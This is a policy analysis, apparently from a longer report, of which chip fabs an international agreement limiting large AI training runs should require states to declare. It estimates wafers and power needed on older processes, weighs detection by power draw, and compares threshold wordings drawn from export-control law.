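| Process | Die area, relative to 5nm | Power, relative to 5nm | Wafers to match 100,000 H100s | Power of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7nm | 1.3 | 1.5 | 4,800–5,500 | 100–110 MW |
| 16nm or 12nm | 3.1 | 3.2 | 11,000–17,000 | 220–290 MW |
| 28nm | 7.1 | 13.6 | 25,000–42,000 | 290–950 MW |

The low wafer counts assume that the older chip runs at the H100's clock speed. The high ones assume a slower clock, based on TSMC's figures for 7nm and 16nm and on the M40's actual clock for 28nm.

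The power estimates are less certain, partly because TSMC's own figures are inconsistent. Its comparison chart implies that a 7nm chip uses 51 percent less power than a 16nm one, while its website gives a saving of up to 55 percent and its annual report for 2018 gives about 65 percent. For 5nm compared with 7nm, the chart implies a saving of 35 percent, while an earlier TSMC report gives 30 percent. The ranges for 7nm and 12nm cover these differences.

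Real chips support the 12nm estimate. The H100 performs 3.4 times as many operations per unit of energy as the V100, close to the 3.2 times expected from the better process alone. So once an accelerator has tensor cores, a newer design doesn't seem to save much energy. For the same computation, a new 12nm accelerator would use about as much electricity as the V100 but need only 40 to 60 percent as many wafers.

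The 28nm estimate is much weaker. According to TSMC's chart, power falls by a factor of 4.3 between 28nm and 16nm, by far the largest drop between neighboring processes. TSMC changed from flat transistors to ones built on fins at this step. But the P100, at 16nm, performs only 30 percent more 32-bit operations per watt than the 28nm M40. That comparison understates the benefit of 16nm, because the P100 runs at a clock speed a third higher and uses part of its die for high-precision circuits that the M40 mostly lacks. The low end of the 28nm range uses the 30 percent figure, and the high end uses the chart.

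The high end is also hard to build because it would put about 1,300 watts into a die the size of an H100, almost twice the H100's maximum. Designers would probably run the chips more slowly and make more of them. NVIDIA says a V100 can deliver 75 to 85 percent of its full performance on 50 to 60 percent of its maximum power. At the midpoints of those ranges, the V100 cluster would grow from 792,000 chips to 990,000, but its power would fall from 238 MW to about 160 MW. NVIDIA (2022) reports a similar tradeoff for the H100, whose 350-watt version delivers 65 percent of the performance for half the power. A state with plenty of old fab capacity could therefore use extra wafers to save electricity.

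These estimates assume that the state has good chip designers, enough memory and working software. They also assume that every part of an H100 would shrink or grow in line with TSMC's average chip, which is only roughly true.

### Number formats, memory and networks

The penalty for using an old process can be much larger or smaller on other measures of an accelerator than on peak 16-bit speed.

Arithmetic on shorter numbers takes less silicon and energy. Jouppi and colleagues cite an estimate that multiplying 8-bit integers can take a sixth of the energy and area of multiplying 16-bit floating-point numbers. This is how the TPU performed so well at 28nm. At 8 bits it performs 1.2 trillion operations per second per watt, compared with 2.8 trillion for the H100, which is about seven years newer. The comparison favors the TPU, which has very slow memory and does little besides multiply, but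 it suggests that 28nm chips can be more useful for AI than the M40 implies.

Among existing chips, 8-bit arithmetic widens the gap. The H100 can train with 8-bit floating-point numbers at twice its 16-bit speed, and the V100 can't, so one H100 training in 8-bit is worth about 16 V100s instead of 8. A new chip made on an old process could also support 8-bit numbers. But using them wouldn't help a developer stay under the training limit in the MIRI draft. Scher and colleagues count the 16-bit equivalent or the actual number of operations, whichever is higher, so an 8-bit operation counts in full.

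Many AI programs spend much of their time waiting for data from memory. Memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read that data, limited four of the six programs that Jouppi and colleagues tested on the TPU. They calculate that giving the TPU the type of memory used on Nvidia's cards of the time would have tripled its achieved speed without changing the 28nm process.

Old logic is much less of a disadvantage for programs limited by memory bandwidth. The H100 reads about 3,000 gigabytes a second from memory, the V100 reads 900 and the P100 reads 720. Matching the total bandwidth of 100,000 H100s would take 333,000 V100s, which draw 100 MW, or 417,000 P100s, which draw 125 MW. Matching their 16-bit arithmetic would take enough P100s to draw 1,400 MW. The difference matters most for running language models, because a chip generating text has to keep rereading the model from memory.

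The cluster of 792,000 V100s would need 3.2 million stacks of HBM, four for each chip. That is more than SemiAnalysis expected China's main HBM producer to make in 2026, and over six times as many as 100,000 H100s use. The stacks on a V100 are an older, slower type, but a state would still have to make or buy millions of them, or accept cheaper memory.

Networking makes old chips worse for training. Splitting one training run over eight times as many chips gives each chip less to calculate between exchanges of data, and a V100's links to its neighbors carry a third as much data as an H100's. The V100s will therefore probably spend more time waiting for data. If they reached only 35 percent of their peak speed while H100s reached 50 percent, the cluster would need 1.1 million V100s and 340 MW. This problem is much smaller for a run that needs only a few thousand old chips.

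### How the training limit changes the answer

The goal of matching 100,000 H100s is arbitrary. The parties to an agreement that bans large training runs need to know which fabs could make enough chips for a banned run, and the answer depends on how large a run the agreement allows.

Suppose a state wants to finish a run in 100 days, which is 8.64 million seconds, at half its chips' peak speed. To reach the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 operations it needs

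10^24 / (8.64 × 10^6 × 0.5) = 2.3 × 10^17 operations per second

at peak. This is about 234 H100s using 16-bit arithmetic, or 1,850 V100s, 10,900 P100s or 34,000 M40s. The table gives the wafers and chip power for that limit and for one a hundred times higher. The two rows for new designs use the ranges estimated from TSMC's ratios.

| Chip | Wafers for 10^24 | Power for 10^24 | Wafers for 10^26 | Power for 10^26 |
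|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (7nm) | 27 | 0.3 MW | 2,700 | 30 MW |
| V100 (12nm) | 66 | 0.6 MW | 6,600 | 56 MW |
| New design, 12nm | 26–40 | 0.5–0.7 MW | 2,600–4,000 | 52–67 MW |
| P100 (16nm) | 230 | 3.3 MW | 23,000 | 330 MW |
| New design, 28nm | 59–97 | 0.7–2.2 MW | 5,900–9,700 | 70–220 MW |
| M40 (28nm) | 690 | 8.5 MW | 69,000 | 850 MW |

At a limit of 10^24 operations, every process in the table is good enough. Even in the worst case, the M40, the 5,000-wafer line could make enough chips in about four days. The draft's other limits are lower. It bans further training of existing models if that training uses more than 10^23 operations, an amount that would take a tenth of the hardware, or about 185 V100s.

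At 10^26, the process matters. A new 12nm design would need less than a month of the same line's output and perhaps 60 MW. A 28nm design might need up to two months and 220 MW, and a state that had only M40s would need more than a year of production and 850 MW. A run that lasts a year needs less than a third of the chips. The V100s would then draw about 15 MW, and a new 28nm design would draw 20 to 60 MW.

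### Where the extra power gives a project away

Data centers that use old chips are easier to detect because they need more electricity, cooling and floor space for the same computing power. Scher and colleagues think that data centers with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents are hard to hide and that intelligence services can probably find ones with around 10,000. They are unsure about data centers with 1,000 and expect those with fewer than 100 to be hard to find.

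If these estimates depend mainly on electrical power, they can be converted for older chips. Ten thousand H100s draw 7 MW. The same 7 MW would run enough V100s to match only about 2,900 H100s, enough P100s to match 500, or enough M40s to match 190. A secret cluster of P100s would therefore become detectable at a twentieth of the computing power of an H100 cluster.

For a run of 10^24 operations in 100 days, this would probably expose the M40s, which would draw 8.5 MW, and might expose the P100s, which would draw 3.3 MW. It would be much less reliable against a new design. At 12nm, the chips would draw the same power as 700 to 1,000 H100s, which is about the level at which Scher and colleagues become unsure. At 28nm, they would draw the same power as 1,000 to 3,200 H100s. A state could also make detection harder by running the chips more slowly, or by putting them in a factory or an ordinary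 data center that already uses several megawatts.

For a training run of 10^26 FLOP, detection doesn't depend much on the process used to make the chips. Even H100s would draw 16 MW, more than the 7 MW that intelligence services can probably detect. The additional power needed at 28nm would still make the project more conspicuous and make it harder for the state to hide the run by spreading it over a year.

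The chips would be much harder to detect at the fab than at the data center. Sixty-six wafers of V100s would be hard to notice in a month's production at almost any commercial fab, and there are many more fabs at 28nm than at 7nm.

### The oldest process whose output matters

The oldest process whose direct output matters is probably somewhere between the 16nm class, which includes 14nm and 12nm, and 28nm.

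The 16nm class belongs on the list under either limit. A few thousand wafers of a new chip design could supply a run of 10^26 operations, and Nvidia's V100 shows that a 12nm accelerator can be good. Fabs also don't need the best DUV machines for such a process.

The case for requiring 28nm fabs to be declared depends on the agreement's limit on training compute. If the agreement bans training runs above 10^26 FLOP, a banned run on 28nm chips would need a large, power-hungry cluster, which other inspections would have a good chance of finding. If the ban starts at 10^24 FLOP, a 28nm fab could make enough chips within days, and the cluster might escape notice. TSMC's 22nm process should be treated the same as 28nm, since TSMC developed it from 28nm and it reduces chip area by only 10 percent.

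A limit of 10^24 gives no natural reason to stop at 28nm. On TSMC's chart, going back to 40nm roughly doubles a chip's area and power again, so a new 40nm design might still reach the limit with 1.4 to 4.5 MW. The draft by Scher and colleagues defines advanced computer chips as those made on 28nm or better processes and treats AI chips as a subset, so a 40nm accelerator would not legally be an AI chip.

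There is a good argument against going as far as 28nm, even with the low limit. A state that needs the equivalent of 234 H100s could more easily hold back a few hundred of the millions of AI chips already in use than design a new accelerator for an old process. This argument is strongest when an agreement begins and weakens as inspectors account for the existing chips and those chips wear out. A drafter could reasonably start with the 16nm class and add 28nm later. A 28nm fab that could be converted to 7nm is a separate risk, which this range doesn't cover.

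The cut-off would also need regular review because training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of AI capability has been falling by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a run that takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^24 in a little over four years, and a 28nm fab could then supply it in days. Their draft would restrict the research behind this trend, but an agreement without that restriction would have to plan for 28nm from the start.

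## Wording the threshold

The wording that misses the fewest relevant fabs combines a test of a fab's machines with a test of its products. A state would declare every logic fab that has an EUV or DUV immersion machine, and any other fab whose chips have features at least as small as those of the 16nm class. A product test alone would miss fabs that could switch to AI chips but haven't, while a machine test alone would miss fabs that get unusually fine patterns out of older equipment.

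The table gives a sample clause for each main option. Each clause completes the sentence "A logic fab is declarable if it ..."

| Test | Sample clause |
|---|---|
| EUV | has a lithography machine that uses light with a wavelength below 15 nm |
| Overlay | has a DUV immersion machine with a dedicated chuck overlay of 2.4 nm or less |
| Node name | makes logic chips at the 16nm or 14nm node or a more advanced one |
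| Transistor type | makes logic chips with non-planar transistors |
| Dimensions | makes logic chips with wires at a pitch of 76 nm or less |
| Multipatterning | has the equipment and working recipes for SADP or SAQP |

Apart from the EUV clause, these tests set the threshold at roughly the 16nm class. Export controls already use versions of several of them, so a drafter can see where the wording has failed. An agreement can use broader wording than export controls do, because a declaration only requires a state to report what it has, while an export control stops sales.

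### Lithography machines and their overlay

The EUV clause is the easiest to apply but gives the worst results, because it exempts every DUV-only fab. It still belongs in a combined clause, since it adds almost no work.

Export controls separate immersion machines by their dedicated chuck overlay, which measures how accurately a machine lines up a new pattern with one it printed earlier. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) adopted limits of 1.5 and 2.4 nm in *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (October 2023). ASML's NXT:2000i and later models fall below 1.5 nm, while the older NXT:1970i and 1980i fall between the two limits.

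The US rule restricted those older models only when the buyer was one of a limited number of advanced fabs, according to ASML's *Statement regarding partial revocation export license* (2024). The Dutch government already required export licenses for the NXT:2000i and its successors, and in September 2024 it added the 1970i and 1980i, as described in ASML's *Statement regarding Dutch government's updated export license requirement* (2024). In August 2026 the Netherlands still prohibited EUV exports to China and required licenses for the more advanced immersion machines, according to TrendForce's *USMCA Enters Annual Review*.

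A clause that limits overlay has to name the test and specify whose figure counts. Raaijmakers notes that dedicated chuck overlay is only one of several overlay tests ASML uses. *EUV Lithography System* (2015), despite its title a trade notice about the immersion machine NXT:1980Di, gives 1.2 nm for this test but 2 nm for alignment between different machines. At 1.2 nm, the 1980Di would have been under the stricter limit, yet the Netherlands didn't require a license for it until 2024. Regulators were presumably using a higher figure, such as the maker's guaranteed maximum.

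A bigger problem is that no overlay value separates fabs that can make AI chips from fabs that can't. Bart Paarhuis of ASML tells Raaijmakers that misaligned layers touch over a smaller area, which raises resistance, slows the chip and wastes energy. So a fab with a worse machine gets slower chips and fewer usable ones, and a determined state could accept that. At the 64 nm wire pitch of TSMC's 16nm process, a fab may tolerate even the 3 nm overlay of a 2010 machine, which the sample clause would exempt.

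A DUV machine's overlay can also improve after it is sold. Fedasiuk and Torres of the American Enterprise Institute report that in December 2024 BIS restricted software that could unlock DUV machines for multipatterning.

A bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), or MATCH Act, would control exports of all DUV immersion machines to China and several other countries, "regardless of overlay or other performance characteristics". Lawmakers later narrowed the provision on cryogenic etching equipment but left the immersion provision intact, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion*.

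The MATCH Act is not yet law. In July its supporters expected to get it into the Senate's annual defense bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Banks, 2026), a news report on the office's page. On December 5, *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* (葉, 2026) reported that Congress was still trying to attach it to that bill and planned a final vote before the year-end recess.

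The bill's opponents mostly object to lost sales and to the United States imposing rules on its allies. China accounts for about 20 percent of ASML's sales, and 葉 cites a JPMorgan estimate that the controls could cut the company's 2028 revenue by 10 percent. A declaration clause with the same wording would not affect those sales unless the agreement tied trade restrictions to the same definition.

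### The case for rules based on what tools can do

Fedasiuk and Torres would keep performance limits but base them on everything a machine can do. They object that current controls depend on the process node or the end use a buyer declares. A company can order a machine for 28nm chips and then use it to make 7nm chips. They report that SMIC has tested an immersion machine designed for 28nm chips for use at 7nm.

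They propose instead to set limits on measurable properties, such as wavelength, lens aperture, overlay and immersion. Officials would no longer have to judge each application or prove that a buyer intended to misuse the machine. Less capable DUV machines would remain exempt.

Export controls rightly don't depend on declared intentions, and an agreement shouldn't either. Their detailed performance limits are less useful for deciding which fabs to declare. SemiAnalysis argues that controls meant to stop China from expanding 14nm production would have to include some KrF machines, because those machines can reach the wire pitch of a 16nm process. But fabs use KrF machines for a wide range of much older chips, so a consistent rule based on what tools can do would require states to declare many fabs that are unlikely ever to make an accelerator.

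Drawing the line at immersion machines is a compromise, but it is easy to apply. An inspector can identify a machine's type without measuring its performance, and all 7nm-class DUV production known so far uses immersion.

Fedasiuk and Torres acknowledge that a state could import a restricted machine in pieces and assemble it at home. US law already addresses this problem for guns, since *The Commerce Control List* (eCFR) counts a complete firearm in kit form as a firearm. An agreement could treat lithography machines the same way. It should also make states report machines that aren't in any fab because, as Patel and colleagues point out, a company can have tools delivered to a warehouse and move them later.

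### Node names and transistor types

In US export law, BIS's *Definitions of Terms* (as in force in August 2026) classifies a logic chip as an "advanced-node integrated circuit" if it has non-planar transistors or a production node of 16/14 nm or less.

Node names are a poor test on their own. SMIC's N+3 has been called both 5nm and 7nm, and Patel and colleagues called it roughly 6nm. BIS ties the term "node" to a chart in a 2016 industry roadmap, so a company can't change a process's legal status by renaming it. But somebody still has to decide which node on the chart a real process matches.

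Transistor type is easier to establish. In a planar transistor, current flows through a flat channel at the surface of the silicon. Non-planar designs raise the channel into a fin, as in FinFETs, or wrap the gate all the way around the channel. The difference is visible in a cross-section under an electron microscope, whatever the company calls the process.

Most chipmakers switched to fins at 16nm or 14nm, so this test sets the threshold in about the right place, but it has exceptions. GlobalFoundries announced a planar 12nm process, on wafers with a buried layer of insulator, that the US definition would cover only because of its node name. TSMC's 20nm process, which had planar transistors, falls outside both halves of the definition even though its wires were as close together as those in its 16nm process.

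Another US rule, with a different cut-off, limits expansion in China by companies that accept federal subsidies for chip factories, with exceptions for "legacy" chips. eCFR's *Legacy semiconductor* defines legacy logic as the 28nm generation or older, with a gate length of at least 28 nm for a planar transistor. A 20nm planar chip is therefore neither legacy under the subsidy rule nor advanced under the export rule.

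### Production and the ability to produce

A definition of advanced chips doesn't by itself determine which fabs to include. The MATCH Act uses the BIS definition in its list of "covered facilities", which includes fabs "engaged in the production" of such chips in China and the other target countries. A fab that could make them but hasn't started would fall outside this part of the bill.

The bill fills much of that gap by naming companies. It also covers any facility that Huawei, Hua Hong or certain other Chinese companies have ever owned or controlled, any that makes chips at their direction, and the facilities of many of their partners. An agreement between states could hardly single out one member's companies like this, so it needs a test of capability.

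BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), the US rule on due diligence by chip foundries, offers a way to handle doubtful cases. It uses the same 16/14nm or non-planar test. Foundries are to presume that any chip meeting this test is a restricted AI chip unless there is evidence otherwise, such as a low transistor count. The count includes every advanced logic die in the package, so a designer can't get under the limit by splitting one large chip into several small ones.

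An agreement could apply the same kind of presumption to fabs. If the MIRI draft presumed that any fab with immersion machines was "potentially producing" AI chips, the state would have to show that the fab wasn't.

### Measured dimensions

Defining the threshold by physical dimensions avoids most arguments about node names. SemiAnalysis recommends basing equipment bans on the pitch of a chip's tightest wiring layer, and the same measure works for deciding which fabs must be declared. That pitch is 64 nm in TSMC's 16nm and Samsung's 14nm processes and about 90 nm in a typical 28nm process.

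The sample clause uses 76 nm, almost halfway between those figures. This is also about the tightest pitch an immersion machine can print in one exposure in production. A fab that makes anything much finer must be using multipatterning, EUV or some other advanced method, so the clause doesn't have to list them all.

A limit on wire spacing needs some margin above the spacing used by the processes it is meant to cover. If the limit were exactly 64 nm, a fab could avoid it by spacing its wires 65 nm apart, barely enlarging its circuits. To avoid a limit of 76 nm, a 16nm-class fab would have to increase its spacing from 64 to 77 nm, which could enlarge a circuit by 20 percent if it grew in one direction, or by 45 percent if it grew in both. A state might accept even that increase, but the transistors would still be non-planar, so a clause that used both tests would still cover the fab.

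Gate pitch could be a useful backup because chipmakers can sometimes make a chip denser while spacing its wires further apart, as Intel did with 18A. However, 18A is still well within the 76 nm limit.

Transistor density is a worse test because it depends on the counting method. The A100 has about 65 million transistors per mm² across its whole die, while the teardown's method, based on standard circuits, gives 108 million for TSMC's N6, a close relative of the A100's process. Designers can also lower a chip's density by choosing larger circuit blocks, without any change at the fab.

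### How CXMT's memory process left US controls

Even a threshold based on a physical measurement can fail if the drafters don't specify how to calculate it. In 2022 the United States controlled equipment for making DRAM, the main type of computer memory, with a half-pitch of 18 nm or less. According to Patel and colleagues, this covered the advanced DRAM process of the Chinese company CXMT. In 2023 BIS changed how companies calculate half-pitch, which put the same process just above the limit, so CXMT was no longer restricted.

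CXMT also changed the name of the process from 17 or 18.5nm to 19nm. Patel and colleagues suspect, but do not show, that lobbying influenced the new calculation. They point out that the US equipment maker Applied Materials had earned more than $3 billion from CXMT. With or without lobbying, a technical correction that few people notice can exempt an important fab.

BIS has since replaced the half-pitch test. A DRAM chip now counts as advanced if its memory cell is smaller than 0.0026 square micrometers, if it stores more than 0.20 gigabits per mm², or if it has more than 3,000 vertical connections through the silicon. A DRAM cell usually takes up about six squares with sides equal to the half-pitch, so the new area limit corresponds to

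√(2,600 nm² / 6) ≈ 21 nm

A process with a half-pitch of 19 nm would therefore fall within the definition again. The new test is also harder to manipulate, because a cell's area doesn't depend on which of its dimensions a company chooses to halve.

The replacement also needed corrections. In December 2024, BIS told companies to measure memory capacity in gigabytes and explained the calculation only for packages and stacks of dies. The current version uses gigabits and also explains how to treat a single die. A gigabyte is eight gigabits, so using the wrong unit could change a density limit by a factor of eight.

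Drafters can reduce this risk by testing each new wording against a list of existing processes before adopting it. If BIS had done this publicly in 2023, outsiders could have seen that the new wording would no longer cover CXMT.

### Multipatterning equipment

A clause about SADP and SAQP comes closest to describing what allows a DUV fab to make advanced logic, but it would be hard to apply. The deposition and etching tools these techniques need are also used for ordinary chipmaking steps. Whether a fab can run SADP depends on how its engineers combine those tools, so inspectors would need to see process recipes.

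The sample clause would also exempt a line that has suitable machines but no working recipe yet, which could be a large loophole. In early 2023 SemiAnalysis estimated that SMIC had more than 100 DUV machines and could reorganize them to process well over 100,000 7nm wafers a month. That estimate considers only lithography, so the real figure would probably be lower, but it shows that a fab may be able to make far more advanced logic than it makes now.

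A clause that names only the two spacer methods also misses litho-etch-litho-etch, which fabs can use to make wires at a 64 nm pitch without spacers. The clause would be better if it covered any method that forms lines closer together than the machine can print in one exposure.

### The MIRI draft's 28nm line

The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues defines advanced computer chips as those made at 28nm or smaller, which includes phone processors, networking chips and many other ordinary products. The US subsidy rule, however, treats 28nm as legacy. A drafter who took the 28nm figure from one text but used the other's wording would change the classification of every 28nm fab.

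The definition relies on a node name without tying it to a chart or a measurement. It also has no rule for classifying memory, whose makers name their processes differently.

The draft uses this broad category mainly for trade, since members need authorization to sell such chips to non-members. The duty to monitor production applies only to actual or potential producers of AI chips. A 28nm fab that makes networking chips would therefore face export restrictions but might never be inspected.

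AI chips are those designed primarily for AI, and may include other hardware that people can effectively repurpose for it. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that no clear line separates AI chips from other chips, and they rely instead on the total computing power of a cluster. This works in a data center, but a fab ships wafers and dies, so inspectors there would have to classify each design.

They also define AI chip manufacturing equipment by its use, so an immersion machine counts if a fab uses it to make AI chips. US end-use controls have a similar weakness. Patel and colleagues describe how a fab can import advanced tools by claiming to make only older logic, even when an automated track connects it to an advanced fab next door.

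Drafters could close part of the gap by requiring states to declare every fab that makes advanced computer chips, as the draft defines them. The 28nm line would then determine which fabs are listed, and inspectors could concentrate on those most likely to make accelerators.

The draft should also make the fab definition easier to update. In an emergency, the head of its inspectorate can immediately change the limits on training, the size of a monitored cluster and the boundaries of restricted research. These changes lapse after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves them. The head can't change the definition of a chip production facility this way, so a correction would have to go through the ordinary process, in which either the United States or China could block it before it took effect.

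### Trying the clauses on five fabs

The table applies each clause to five kinds of production line, none of which has an EUV machine:

- TSMC's original 7nm line has FinFETs and wires at a 40 nm pitch.
- SMIC's N+3 line has FinFETs and wires at a 32.5 nm pitch, for which it needs SAQP.
- The 14nm line has FinFETs, wires at a 64 nm pitch, and fins close enough together to need SADP.
- The 28nm line makes planar transistors on immersion machines, with one exposure per layer.
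- The research line has one recent immersion machine. Its engineers have etched fins with SAQP on test wafers, but they have not made a working chip.

| Clause | TSMC 7nm | SMIC N+3 | 14nm FinFET | 28nm planar | Research line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EUV machine | No | No | No | No | No |
| Immersion, overlay of 2.4 nm or less | Yes | Yes | Depends on machines | Depends on machines | Yes |
| Any immersion machine | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
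| 16/14nm node or better | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Non-planar transistors | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Wire pitch of 76 nm or less | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| SADP or SAQP | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 28nm node or better | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

All the product tests, including the current US definition, cover the 7nm and 14nm-class lines. The tests differ mainly in how easily a company can design around them or dispute the result.

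The 28nm line is the hardest case. Its present output matters for AI only if the agreement bans fairly small training runs, but its machines could help make much better chips after a conversion. An agreement that leaves out this line depends on outsiders noticing the conversion in time.

The research line could make enough chips to matter under the MIRI draft's limit, because a banned run of 10^24 operations in 100 days would take only about 27 wafers of A100s. A blanket exemption for research would therefore be risky. Exempting only laboratories that process a few wafers a year would be safer, provided they still reported their machines.

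### The combination that misses least

A combined clause could read:

*Each Party shall declare every logic fab that (a) has an EUV or DUV immersion lithography machine, whether or not the machine is in use, or (b) has made logic circuits, by any method, with non-planar transistors or with wires at a pitch of 76 nm or less.*

Part (a) alone covers all five lines in the table. Part (b) is for fabs that don't fit the table, such as one that makes 14nm chips with quadruple patterning on dry DUV machines. It would also cover a fab that used nanoimprint lithography, which stamps the pattern onto the wafer, or a method nobody has commercialized yet. Because part (b) refers to circuits the fab "has made", a state couldn't take a fab off the list by pausing production before an inspection.

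If drafters consider part (a) too broad, they could limit it to immersion fabs that can also run multipatterning. That version would still cover four of the five lines and exempt ordinary 28nm production. But it would bring back the dispute over recipes and leave out a line that needs only a new process to become relevant.

A better way to limit the burden is to require less reporting from some declared fabs. A fab that falls only under part (a) could report its machines, its products and any major equipment changes. A fab that falls under part (b) would also account for its wafers, since it already has a process good enough to make a useful accelerator.

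The clause would still miss a fab that has only dry lithography machines and is preparing to make its first advanced wafers. It would also miss a building with no lithography machines yet, so states should have to declare planned fabs when they order the equipment.

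## Which fabs and states each threshold would cover

An EUV-only threshold would cover about 13 logic fabs belonging to four companies, none of them in China. Extending it to 7nm-class chips made by any method would add China's most advanced fabs, for a total of perhaps 20. Extending it to the 16nm class would bring the total to about 30, adding two companies but no states. A threshold that covered every logic fab with an immersion machine would include between 50 and 150 fabs, many of which make chips for cars, phones and industrial equipment.

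### Counting the fabs

The industry association SEMI keeps the most complete lists of fabs. SEMI's *World Fab Watch* (2026) lists over 1,600 fabs, research lines and pilot lines, but many work on small wafers with old equipment. Immersion machines are mostly in fabs that use 300 mm wafers, and SEMI's *300mm Fab Outlook Report* (2026) tracks 424 of these fabs and lines. That figure is an upper limit, since it includes memory, power chips and research. SEMI sells a breakdown by process, but its free summary doesn't include one.

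The estimates below are therefore based mostly on sites that companies had announced by late 2026. Each campus counts as one fab, even if it has several buildings. Counting each building separately could double the number of fabs in the first row.

| Cut-off | Logic fabs | Companies | States | Fabs in China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EUV machine | 12–15 | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| 7nm-class by any method | 16–24 | 6–7 | 7 | 3–8 |
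| 16/14nm or non-planar | 24–35 | 8–9 | 7 | 4–10 |
| Any immersion machine | 50–150 | 15–25 | 10–12 | 15–40 |

The EUV row is the most reliable. TSMC has about five EUV sites in Taiwan and one in Arizona. Samsung has two in South Korea and is equipping another in Texas. Intel has sites in Oregon, Arizona and Ireland, and the Japanese startup Rapidus has a pilot line in Hokkaido. This fits Scher and Thiergart's figure of fewer than 20 fabs for leading-edge AI chips. A few research centers, such as imec in Belgium, also use EUV machines and would add a state or two if the agreement covered them.

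Shipment data can't replace this list. ASML (2025) reports selling 145 EUV machines from 2023 to 2025 but doesn't say how many went to logic fabs, and memory makers buy them too. Tom's Hardware's *ASML projects $71 billion in revenue by 2030* mentions one of the newest models at a fab owned by the memory maker SK hynix.

A 7nm threshold would add China and Israel, where Intel makes chips on its DUV-only Intel 7 process. The range for China is wide because outsiders can't tell which of the fabs linked to SMIC, Hua Hong and Huawei already have a working 7nm-class process.

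The 16/14nm cut-off adds GlobalFoundries in New York State and UMC in Taiwan, along with older TSMC and Samsung fabs. A few of the fabs in China belong to foreign companies, including one of these TSMC fabs, in Nanjing. Germany would join the list when TSMC's joint venture in Dresden starts production, planned for 2027.

The estimate in the last row is close to a guess. Its low end counts the better-known sites, and its high end allows for separate buildings and lesser-known fabs. The row adds Germany, France and Singapore, and India is building a 28nm fab. EPP Europe News' *Global 300mm semiconductor fab capacity to reach all-time high in 2026* lists 13 companies that were expanding 300 mm production. Three of them (Infineon, STMicroelectronics and Texas Instruments) sell largely to carmakers and industrial customers. Whether their fabs would have to be declared depends on which machines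 each fab has.

### Who would carry an EUV-only threshold

An EUV-only threshold seems to cover nearly all advanced chipmaking capacity by volume. SemiMedia (2025) reported that in mid-2025 SEMI expected the world's capacity at 7nm and below to pass 1 million wafers a month in 2026. Estimates of China's capacity range from under 20,000 to about 60,000 wafers a month, or roughly 2 to 6 percent of the total.

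But the missing few percent would be all of China's advanced logic. China, the world's biggest buyer of lithography equipment, would not have to declare any logic fabs. It was ASML's largest market in both 2024 and 2025, and accounted for €9.5 billion of the company's €32.7 billion in sales in 2025.

Under an EUV-only threshold, the United States would declare Intel's most advanced fabs and the TSMC and Samsung plants it has paid to attract. South Korea, Japan and Ireland would declare their EUV fabs. China would have no logic fab to declare, although it is the state the others would most want to check. The other parties would probably not accept these terms, and a US president who sent such a treaty to the Senate would probably lose the vote.

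Taiwan has more EUV logic fabs than any state on the list, but most governments don't recognize it as a state, so drafters would need a special arrangement for it under every threshold. There is a precedent in nuclear safeguards, where the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects Taiwan's facilities even though Taiwan isn't a member.

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) think monitoring chip production is feasible because only a handful of fabs, packaging plants and memory makers matter. They also think nobody could currently build a covert fab for frontier AI chips. They expect covert fabs to become possible as the computing power needed for a violation falls, but they expect hidden data centers to become a problem sooner.

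This may well be right about covert fabs, but under an EUV-only threshold a state wouldn't need one. SMIC could make accelerators at sites industry analysts already know about, without having to declare them. Koopmanschap and Barten's argument also works only if their "handful" of fabs includes China's DUV fabs. With a 7nm threshold it still can, but the total would exceed a handful somewhere between a threshold at the 16nm class and one that covers all immersion fabs.

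### China's own EUV machines

The imbalance would shrink if China began using EUV machines of its own. Chinese engineers have built a prototype in Shenzhen. Asia Times, relaying a Reuters investigation, reports that they completed it in early 2025 and that it generates EUV light but has not yet made a working chip. Huawei coordinates the companies and state institutes involved. The government wants working chips by 2028, while people close to the project consider 2030 more realistic, according to TechSpot's *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine*.

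The mirrors seem to be the hardest part of an extreme UV machine for China to build. China has struggled to match the optics of Carl Zeiss, ASML's German supplier, according to Modern Diplomacy's *Inside China’s Secret Push to Build Its Own Extreme UV Chip Machine*.

In October 2026, Richard Yu, who runs Huawei's consumer business, confirmed that China is developing EUV lithography, according to WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026). The following week, the Shanghai startup Langdao Silex showed a prototype 15-watt EUV light source. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, puts it three to five years from mass production, with power and long-term stability as the main obstacles. ASML's production machines use sources of 250 watts or more.

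Experts who spoke to the Korea Herald doubt that China can develop a viable EUV machine within a decade (Jo 2026, *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*). Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University suggests that China's announcements of progress are partly meant to persuade the United States that its export controls are pointless. Kim Hyung-joon of Seoul National University points to the pressure on state-funded projects to show results. The shorter timelines come mostly from people who are building the machines or funding them, so the later dates seem more likely for commercial production.

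The parties to an agreement would have to worry earlier than that, because a commercially useless machine could still make enough chips to matter. ASML reached about 125 wafers an hour with a 250-watt source. If speed is proportional to power, a 15-watt machine would expose 7.5 wafers an hour. A 5nm-class wafer needs about 15 EUV exposures, and matching 1,000 H100s takes about 36 wafers, so the job would require 540 exposures, or three days of work. A Chinese machine would probably be much slower because of worse mirrors and frequent breakdowns, and Langdao Silex has shown only a light source, which is one part of a lithography machine. But even at a tenth of the speed, the job would take a month.

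Under an EUV-only threshold, a working Chinese EUV machine would make only one fab declarable. SMIC's DUV lines would stay exempt, and they would probably keep making most of China's accelerators for years. ASML's delivery records would also no longer cover every EUV machine. And because installing EUV would make a fab declarable, a state that wanted to hide its output would have a reason to keep making its accelerators on DUV.

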